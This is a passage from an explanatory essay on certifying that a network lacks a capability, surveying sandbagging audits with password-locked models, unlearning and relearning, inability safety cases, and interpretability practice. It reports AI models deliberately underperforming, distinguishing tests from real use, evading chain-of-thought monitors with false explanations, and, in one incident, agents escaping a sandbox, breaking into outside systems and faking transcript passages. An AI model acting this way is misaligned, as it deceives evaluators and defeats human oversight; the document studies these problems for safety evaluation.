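Many abilities could still share a mechanism. If a broad capability always needed it, the inspector could test for that mechanism instead of every possible form of the capability.

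Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) linked in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, to attention heads called induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. They formed early in training, at the same time as models suddenly became better at using earlier text, and removing them from small models made in-context learning much worse. However, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) found that when larger models learn a task from a few examples, they depend more on other heads, which encode the task. An inspector who tested only for induction heads would miss these more important heads.

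The Anthropic researchers think the words the J-lens reads act as a shared workspace, where one part of the network can store a result that many others can use. About 25 of these words are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They appear in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

To test whether different parts of the model use the same representation, the researchers swapped the representation of one item for that of another in prompts that asked different things about the first item. When they replaced "France" with "China", for example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the model gave the new item's answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

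They also gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks while removing the ten strongest of these words at every position, except words the model was about to say.

| Effect of the strongest removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Performance well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions, reasoning in several steps, translation, writing sonnets |
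| Less harm if the model wrote out its steps | Mathematics word problems |

These results make the workspace the most promising candidate so far. A network without one might be unable to reason silently through several steps. But it could still have considerable language ability, since the model could still judge grammar and write fluently after its workspace was removed. It might also compensate by writing its reasoning down, as the model did with the mathematics problems. A test would have to cover written reasoning too, or the certificate would have to exclude it.

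The lens can also miss information that a model is using. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked Claude for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. Someone who had seen only the lens output from the first task would have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

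Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a new version of the lens that finds unspoken steps more reliably, which means that the original missed some of them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, also distinguishes the space the lens reads from the space the model uses. The first is only meant to approximate the second.

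A bigger problem is that planning doesn't require a workspace made of words. Leela and the Sokoban agent both plan without a vocabulary. At best, the workspace is necessary for certain kinds of reasoning in language models. The inspector could try the lens on the quadrotor's vision-language model, but not on the small network that controls its motors.

To use any shared part as a test for absence, researchers would have to show that the capability can't exist without it. Finding the part in every capable model they examine would support this, but a network with another design might do the same job without it. They would also need a detector that reliably finds the part in networks trained in different ways, and an estimate of how often the detector fails. Finally, they would have to find out whether a network that lacks the part could develop it through training within the elicitation budget.

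Some necessary conditions are simpler and follow from a network's design. If a controller keeps no memory between camera frames, and none of its outputs come back as input, it can't carry a plan from one frame to the next. The inspector can check both conditions from the wiring without interpreting any activations. The check wouldn't rule out the network working out a new plan for each frame, as Leela does for each chess position.

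## Tests on models with hidden, removed or untaught capabilities

When a search finds no planning in a network, researchers usually can't tell whether the network can't plan or the search missed it. To measure how often a method gets this wrong, they build networks whose capabilities they already know. They hide a capability in a network, try to remove it, or train the network without teaching it. They can then count false negatives, where an auditor misses a capability the network has, and false positives, where an auditor suspects one it lacks.

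### An auditing game with five models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set up such an experiment as a game between two teams (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five language models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers call such models password-locked. They are useful for testing auditors because anyone with the password can confirm that the capability remains. The other three models were honest, although the team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages while reasoning.

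The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first round it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
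| Oak | Sandbagging on one set of cybersecurity tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one safe to deploy. With training, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its mind about Oak, for a final score of two out of five, slightly worse than chance. Its confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagger. The team had done better in a practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

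The mistake about Yew matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model to compare it with, but they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so they mistook its real limits for concealment. The drone inspector could make the same mistake with a large controller that really can't write code.

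The game didn't include any model that had lost a capability. Its rules allowed the honest models to score at most five percentage points below the models they came from. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because they couldn't reliably verify that a model had lost a capability rather than learned to hide it.

### What the auditors saw inside

The auditors trained linear probes to detect, from a model's activations, whether they had told it to play an honest or a dishonest character. They hoped the same probes would give high scores when a model was deliberately answering badly.

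The probes worked on Cedar. Their scores were high on many tasks, both in the middle of the network and at the end, and later analysis showed that the scores fell when the prompt contained the password. The auditors would have made better predictions in the first round if they had relied on the probes. They didn't rely on them because they couldn't tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception or something else.

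The auditors had good reason to be cautious. Baobab, an honest model, often used double negatives, which also raised its scores. The auditors noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with those from a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the auditors used a larger and more varied set.

The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors learned this by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that its probe scores didn't rise. They therefore ignored Oak's low scores, which would otherwise have been evidence that it was honest. A certificate that relies on a negative probe result should include a check like this, although passing it would only show that the probe detects underperformance when the model has been told to underperform.

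After the game, the researchers tried other methods, knowing the answers. In Cedar and Oak, sparse autoencoders showed active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made the auditors suspicious. But in the unmodified model that both came from, the most active feature during the tests was for refusing unethical requests, though the model refused nothing. An auditor could have taken that as a sign of sandbagging too. The researchers disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

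The researchers also added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't. The results varied too much between tasks for a rise in accuracy to be a reliable sign of sandbagging.

### One worked example

Training each model on a single correct solution to one of the test problems was the most effective method. In Cedar, this always raised performance above the level that the password unlocked. In Oak, it raised the score on the cybersecurity tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time and learned this only after the game.

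Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always responded in the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the example. Oak gained more from the example than the 13 points it gained from the password alone, so the example must have done more than reveal what Oak was hiding.

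These false alarms matter less for a certificate of absence than they did in the game. The auditors had to decide whether a low score was deliberate, but the drone inspector only needs to know how well the network can perform after an agreed amount of training. If a single example lifts the controller above the threshold, it fails the inspection, whether it was sandbagging or poorly trained. The inspector would still have to test it on new problems, because it could otherwise score above the threshold by copying the example.

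However, the training may have to target the hidden capability itself. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the cybersecurity tasks by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its cybersecurity score at all. An inspector who didn't think to test for coding might therefore train the controller on several other tasks and never unlock its ability to code. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on sandbagging models in earlier studies, didn't help with either model.

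Taylor and colleagues give several reasons not to generalize too far from their results. They trained the sandbagging into the models directly, so Cedar and Oak didn't have to reason about when to underperform. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to serve some goal of their own. All the tasks had clear right answers, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model.

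### Newer attempts to find what is hidden

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 sandbagging versions of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then tried to undo the sandbagging by changing the models' activations, without further training. In their account, early layers in most of these versions encode a signal to underperform along one direction in the residual stream, and a later layer uses this signal when determining the answer.

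To find the direction, they compared average activations on 40 questions that each model answered both honestly and badly. Then they replaced the signal with its usual honest value:

$$h_\ell\ \mapsto\ h_\ell+\big(t_\ell-h_\ell^\top v_\ell\big)\,v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $v_\ell$ is the direction, and $t_\ell$ is the average position of $h_\ell$ along $v_\ell$ when the model answers honestly. The edit should work only after the last layer that writes the signal and before the first layer that uses it. If the edit comes earlier, later layers write the signal again, and if it comes later, the model has already computed a wrong answer.

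For three of the four sandbagging methods, this single edit restored the full capability in 28 of 33 versions, with a median recovery of 96% on new questions. The fourth method changes the activations as a whole across many layers. The edit failed in every layer of those models even though they still had the capability, so an auditor who searched every layer for such a direction would have missed the capability.

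Tan and colleagues unlocked these last models by replaying the attention data that the password normally produces, and the password's exact content mattered little. But both methods work only if researchers can already get honest answers from the model. An auditor with 40 honest answers from a suspicious model would already have proof of the capability, so these methods are more useful for studying how sandbagging works than for ruling it out.

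Probes aren't yet reliable enough to fill this gap. In its summary of the field, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes' performance varies from model to model and that they struggle with unfamiliar types of deception. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a safe substitute. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), leading models in one experiment got past a monitor of their reasoning 16–36% of the time by writing false explanations.

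### How much comes back after unlearning

A company can also try to remove knowledge or a capability from a trained network through further training or direct editing, which is called unlearning. Experimenters know what the network could do before unlearning, so they can measure how much is left.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949 and the network had learned that instead. If a method really removes the fact, the weights afterward should be the same in both cases, apart from random differences in training. In symbols,

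$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after it, and $Y$ for the correct answer. The equation says that the final weights carry no information about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger designed a test. They made a model unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so if the other answers came back, the model must still have contained them.

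Retraining brought back most of the answers. For facts from the original training, models put through any of the three unlearning methods tested regained at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. This figure covers only cases where unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Facts that researchers had added in a separate round of training before unlearning were harder to recover, so tests that use such facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

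Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge without using similar facts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training on general web text restored a model's performance on biology questions, usually within 100 steps. Some knowledge can also return while a model is unlearning something else. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), unlearning biology lowered a model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%, but accuracy rose to 41.1% after the model then unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after physics.

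Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The original model got 57.6% right. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost in unlearning came back.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
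|---|---|---|---|
| Push activations toward a random direction | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Push MLP outputs away from their original values | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| The same, with the main shared directions filtered out of each update | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| The same, with the authors' own method added | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by which directions in the activations each method changes. Most unlearning methods mainly change the few directions along which activations vary most, and retraining quickly changes these back. Their theory gives the share of the change in direction $k$ that retraining reverses as roughly

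$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of training steps, and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would therefore take a hundred times as many steps to restore. The new method concentrates its changes in these low-variance directions.

It is hard to tell whether this removes knowledge or only makes it slower to recover. The formula suggests that enough training would still undo the changes, though Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining may never reliably undo some of them. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning speed is a poor measure when a method is designed to make retraining difficult. An inspector who saw only the 18% could mistake knowledge that is harder to recover for knowledge that is gone.

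### Audits of what unlearning leaves behind

Looking at the activations after unlearning might settle the matter. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared activations before and after unlearning and asked what each revealed about whether a text belonged to the removed data. They split the information in the earlier activations, $B$, into two parts:

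$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{removed}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $Y$ records whether the text belonged to the removed data. The residual part is information that the activations contain both before and after unlearning. All the main unlearning methods tested on Llama left information that a linear probe could read. Models with more residual information were also more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct removed text, so the measurement is some evidence of what other people could recover.

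Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning. That seems too optimistic, because their method gives only a lower bound on the residual, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that nothing remains. They use logistic regressions on the network's last hidden layer, which would miss information that isn't encoded linearly, as linear probes for color did in Othello-GPT. A high estimate is still good evidence that something remains.

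A high value can also be misleading. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain from scratch. They made one network unlearn a category, such as cats, and trained another without any pictures of cats. Neither network ever labeled a picture as a cat. They then used two methods to test whether each network's activations still distinguished cats from other categories. One was a linear probe. The other averaged the activations for five pictures of cats and checked whether the activations for new cat pictures were closer to this average than to the averages for other categories. They repeated this for ten categories in each of two image collections, one with 10 categories and the other with 100.

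| Network | Probe, 10 categories | Five-picture test, 10 categories | Probe, 100 categories | Five-picture test, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 98.0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Never taught the category | 91.8% | 41.5% | 87.4% | 25.5% |

The probe identified 91.8% of the cat pictures using a network that had never seen cats. Features the network had learned for telling dogs from horses, for example, could also help a probe pick out cats. The probe scored only about six points higher on a network that had unlearned cats. An auditor who saw only the 91.8% figure might conclude that the company had taught the network about cats and was hiding it.

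With 100 categories, the five-picture test was wrong in the other direction. Its recognition rate fell from 67.9% before unlearning to 25.5% afterward, the same as in the network never trained on the category. But the probe still scored five points higher than it did in that network, so an auditor relying on the five-picture test might wrongly conclude that the removal was complete. Habbati and colleagues conclude that unlearning can satisfy audits like the five-picture test without erasing anything. Their results come from one type of small image network, so the exact sizes of these errors may not carry over to language models.

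Tests that retrain part of the network need the same comparison. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, retrained only the last layer of image classifiers, using randomly generated activations instead of real pictures. Networks that had never seen a category then recognized an average of 33% of its pictures in a 10-category dataset and 47% in a 100-category one. In the 10-category dataset, the averages for ten unlearning methods ranged from 23% to 96%. One method scored 33%, which would look like a failure to forget without the result from the never-taught networks.

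Dehghani and colleagues therefore count only what a network recovers beyond what a never-taught network of the same design achieves. This comparison is practical for small image classifiers, but for a large language model, training the never-taught network could cost about as much as training the model itself.

### Capabilities that nobody taught

A few researchers have trained such language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the original training documents. They found no harm to the models' unrelated abilities.

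O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards they had added to models after training could withstand. Their paper cites several studies, including one by Che and colleagues (2025), in which a few hundred steps or fewer undid other safeguards of that kind.

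The filtered models might still learn the missing knowledge if they were trained beyond these limits. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training. The models could also use the missing knowledge when someone put it in the prompt, and none of the tested defenses withstood further training combined with documents in the prompt. A certificate based on this experiment would have to exclude the use of search tools and helpful documents, or claim only that the knowledge isn't in the weights. The method also wouldn't help certify that a model can't plan, because nobody knows how to filter planning out of training data.

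In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to get a similar result without filtering all the training data. In their first experiment, on networks of 100 million parameters, they trained one network on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only network until their outputs were almost identical on text in both languages. They also trained a new network with random weights to imitate the English-only network.

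All three networks now behaved almost identically, so testing their outputs would have led to the same conclusion about Korean for each. Lee and colleagues then trained each network on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual network learned it quickly, while the new network learned about as slowly as the one that had never seen Korean. The researchers found the same pattern when the missing skill was multiplication and division.

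Distillation trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one, so a capability that never shows up in those outputs mostly doesn't transfer. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress an unwanted capability in a network, then distilled that network into a new one. The new network relearned the capability much more slowly than the network that had only gone through unlearning, and sometimes about as slowly as a network trained on filtered data.

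A full distillation is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old network:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The copy is undamaged when $\alpha$ is 0 and keeps almost nothing of the old network as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The more the researchers damaged the copy before repairing it by distillation, the more slowly it relearned the capability. At the strongest settings, it was as resistant to relearning as a network trained on filtered data and took 60–80% as much compute.

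The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues tried the method in a realistic test, on Gemma 2 2B with questions about biology and cybersecurity. The model became more resistant to seven kinds of retraining but lost almost 5% on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the damaged model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as in its original training.

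Distillation might suit the drone company better than filtering. The company could train a new, smaller controller to imitate the old one using only camera frames and motor commands. The ability to write code would probably not survive, because the new controller would have nothing to learn it from. But the ability to plan might survive, because the controller may have to learn to plan in order to imitate well-planned flights.

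### Looking inside compared with further training

So far, further training has been better than inspecting a model's internals at telling a hidden capability from an absent one. In the auditing game, one worked example restored performance in both sandbaggers, while probes worked on only one. Deeb and Roger point to a similar failure after unlearning. When a method has scrambled a model's activations on a topic, probes do badly, although people can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. Probes miss knowledge that remains in the weights but doesn't reach the activations.

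Lee and colleagues' three networks are the clearest example of what training can reveal. Their outputs matched, and the difference appeared only in how fast they learned Korean. Examining the weights or activations might also have revealed it, but only with a method that detects unused knowledge of Korean and doesn't give the same result for the network that never had any. None of the audits of internals described here has passed such a test on a language model.

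Training requires correct examples or a way to judge answers, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a more capable model might perform well when it detects training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. If the training rewards good answers instead of showing examples, a model could avoid ever producing a good answer, leaving nothing to reward. Cedar and Oak used neither strategy, so the game doesn't show how well training would work against a model that did.

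Inspecting a model's internals could help with those cases, for example by detecting that the model distinguishes training from use. It is also faster than training and doesn't change the network. But to rely on it for a certificate, an inspector would need to know how often it misses a hidden capability. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses at most 5% of hidden capabilities, auditors would have to catch all of 59 independent test cases. The auditing game had two sandbaggers, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from it.

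## How claims of inability are made in practice

Nobody yet knows how often an inspection of a network's internals would miss a hidden capability, but AI companies still have to decide which models to release. They often justify a release by claiming that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that a safety case for AI could use, and illustrates them by comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if a reliable security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

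An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. Clymer and colleagues break it down into six claims:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to cause harm, has identified how someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed safe test tasks, and a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
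3. The system fails the tasks even after further training on them.
4. Further training reliably brings out the capability if the system has it.
5. The system will still fail the tasks after whatever it learns, or whatever people change in it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to cause harm as the users and the system itself.

None of these claims mentions the network's internals. The main evidence is a failed attempt to teach the system the tasks, usually by training it on examples of people doing them. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons why such training might not bring out a capability. The examples may be too few or too similar, the system may only be able to do the task differently from the way people do it, or the training may go wrong. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training.

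They therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. For example, if the concern were that a drone could plan a 50-step route, the inspector would try to show that its network can't plan a five-step route.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that an argument for inability could include tests of how well the system plans. Poor results would help developers argue that the system won't think of a way to cause harm that the red team missed. They also discuss interpretability, but as a way to control a capable system by detecting when it is devising a dangerous plan. In 2024, they judged interpretability methods too coarse to justify safety even for that purpose.

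### An example from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. It begins with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In the paper's example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

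The test tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. The developer must show that the system doesn't raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To set that level, evaluators need to know how well such people and apprentices each do on the exercises without the system.

When the concern is the most dangerous attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to try the best known prompts, tools and further training, and to stop only when more effort brings little improvement. A government might still have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and train the system better than the evaluators could, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the permitted score low enough to allow for this.

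The template also includes claims that nothing has been left out. One is that evaluators can underestimate a system only if they don't try hard enough or the system is sandbagging. Another is that the test tasks are adequate once someone has checked the choice of tasks and the passing scores. Goemans and colleagues assume both claims without giving evidence. They call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

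Claims of inability rely mainly on further training to guard against sandbagging. In the auditing game, training on one worked example restored Oak's performance on the cybersecurity tasks, but training on other tasks didn't. Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a safety case can contain, but their template uses no evidence from inside the model.

They also point out that the template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities instead. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the six claims in the general argument, and the claims were independent, the developer should be only about 74% sure that all six hold. If one were false, the system might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it.

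### When developers can't rule a capability out

Inability arguments work only while systems are weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them, and noted that system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, arguably already did. It also predicted that they would not remain the main argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) made the same prediction about arguments that a system can't manipulate people, and added that control arguments would eventually fail too, because they also assume that the system's capabilities stay below some level.

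The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted as if the models might have this capability, although they hadn't shown that it was present. This is a reasonable default for the drone inspector as well.

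Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Testing has become less reliable since then, so the assumptions they left without evidence are now harder to defend.

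### Harmless without written reasoning

A developer who can't show that a model is harmless may still be able to show that it can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes combining this claim with evidence that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning the model writes.

The first part is an inability claim, and a test of it can overestimate or underestimate what the model can do without writing. If evaluators block the model's reasoning section but let it write a long answer, it can reason in the answer, and they will overestimate its ability. If they allow no extra text, they may underestimate it. Schulz cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler, which let them do more computation. A model could also sandbag,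 meaning deliberately underperform, and either kind of underestimate could lead to a false certificate.

Mathematical limits on what a transformer can do in one pass hold however its weights are trained, so they could support a claim of inability. But they mostly apply to very long inputs, and nobody has shown that planning an attack requires solving a problem they cover.

This argument relies on models being bad at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, but they are getting better at it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for every new model.

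The other part of Schulz's argument also depends on a claim of inability, that the model can't disguise its reasoning from the monitor. Emmons and colleagues tested this by giving models increasing amounts of help. The researchers explained the monitor, suggested ways to evade it, provided private space for planning, searched automatically for better prompts and finally trained the models against the monitor. With enough of this training, the models evaded it completely.

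The result depends on how hard evaluators try to elicit the ability, so Schulz asks how much help they must give a model before they can conclude that it lacks this ability. For a model in wide use, he says they must give every kind of help that a prompt can provide, because the model will probably come across published descriptions of how to evade monitors. He doesn't say how much training is enough, because evaluators would have to compare the pressure they applied with the pressure applied in the model's original training, and nobody knows how to do that rigorously.

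### What companies use internals for

Companies examine models' internals before release, mostly to find out why a model behaves as it does. The best-known case is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model did nothing harmful in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. The model then mentioned tests less often, and steering away from some of the directions made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

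This evidence concerns what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, but it shows how a model's internals can be used to challenge a claim that something is absent. The test had found no misbehavior, but a few examples were enough to show that this result was misleading. If steering had changed nothing, the researchers would have learned much less, because they might have chosen the wrong directions.

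Anthropic used a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Unlike with a probe, an auditor doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. But a description could leave out planning even when the activations encode it, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require descriptions to be faithful.

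Risk reports divide the evidence in a similar way. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to writing reports that comply with laws in California and New York and with the EU's code of practice. For the risk that a model misbehaves on its own, it sorts evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It lists interpretability results under motive. Under means, which covers what the model can do, it lists benchmarks, tests of research and engineering skills, records of the model's contribution to real research, and tests of whether the model can reason covertly.

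No company appears to have published a system card or risk report in 2026 that uses interpretability to show that a model lacks a capability. When companies have claimed that a model can't do something, they have relied on tests of its behavior.

Investigators don't always examine a model's internals, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability or activations. The agents had successfully faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

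### What the laboratories expect from interpretability

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, which would be likely to find a wide range of problems and would show a model's strengths and weaknesses. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To certify that a capability is absent, an inspector would also need to know which problems such a tool misses and how often.

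Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now choose problems that matter for safety and measure their progress on concrete tasks. They think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, though they don't rule it out or want everyone to stop trying.

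The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. An inspector trying to certify that a controller can't plan would have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder that accounts for 95% of the variation in the controller's activations is better than one that accounts for 90%, but the inspector couldn't use either figure to work out the probability that the controller can plan.

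One reader objected to the change of direction, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for the post and thought the outcome had been foreseeable.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, still defends the aim of complete understanding. He wants researchers to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and expects this deeper understanding to hold up better as models change. Such understanding would also better support claims that a network lacks a capability. If a circuit is necessary for planning in a particular network, removing it stops the network from planning, and backup components can't take over, though another network might plan without that circuit.

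Cammarata is more hopeful than most that researchers can understand large networks in detail, but Henry points out that his team hasn't begun full audits of its largest models.

In December 2026, Anthropic's team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, including attacks on real computer systems. Another is that models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. Tools that turn activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

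A monitor can be useful even if it misses many problems, because people can deal with each one it catches. But a certificate that a capability is absent is of little use unless the method behind it rarely misses anything. So Anthropic can reasonably rely on interpretability tools for some purposes while an inspector refuses to sign a certificate based on them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

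### Inspecting a weapon in service

If two countries agreed not to use drones that can plan their own routes, an inspector might have to check a drone already in service. Robert Wiblin writes in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that nobody can tell which models, if any, people should trust to operate military equipment autonomously. There seems to be no published procedure for certifying from a weapon's weights that it lacks a capability. The closest guidance comes from proposals about commercial models and about verifying how developers trained them.

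An inspector would first need access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of commercial models often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and only the highest includes the white-box access that the drone inspector has had so far.

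A military would have stronger reasons than a company to refuse. An enemy who obtained the weights could use them to work out which images make the drone fail. Charnock and colleagues discuss two technologies that might help:

- A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where an inspector's software could run on the weights without revealing them.
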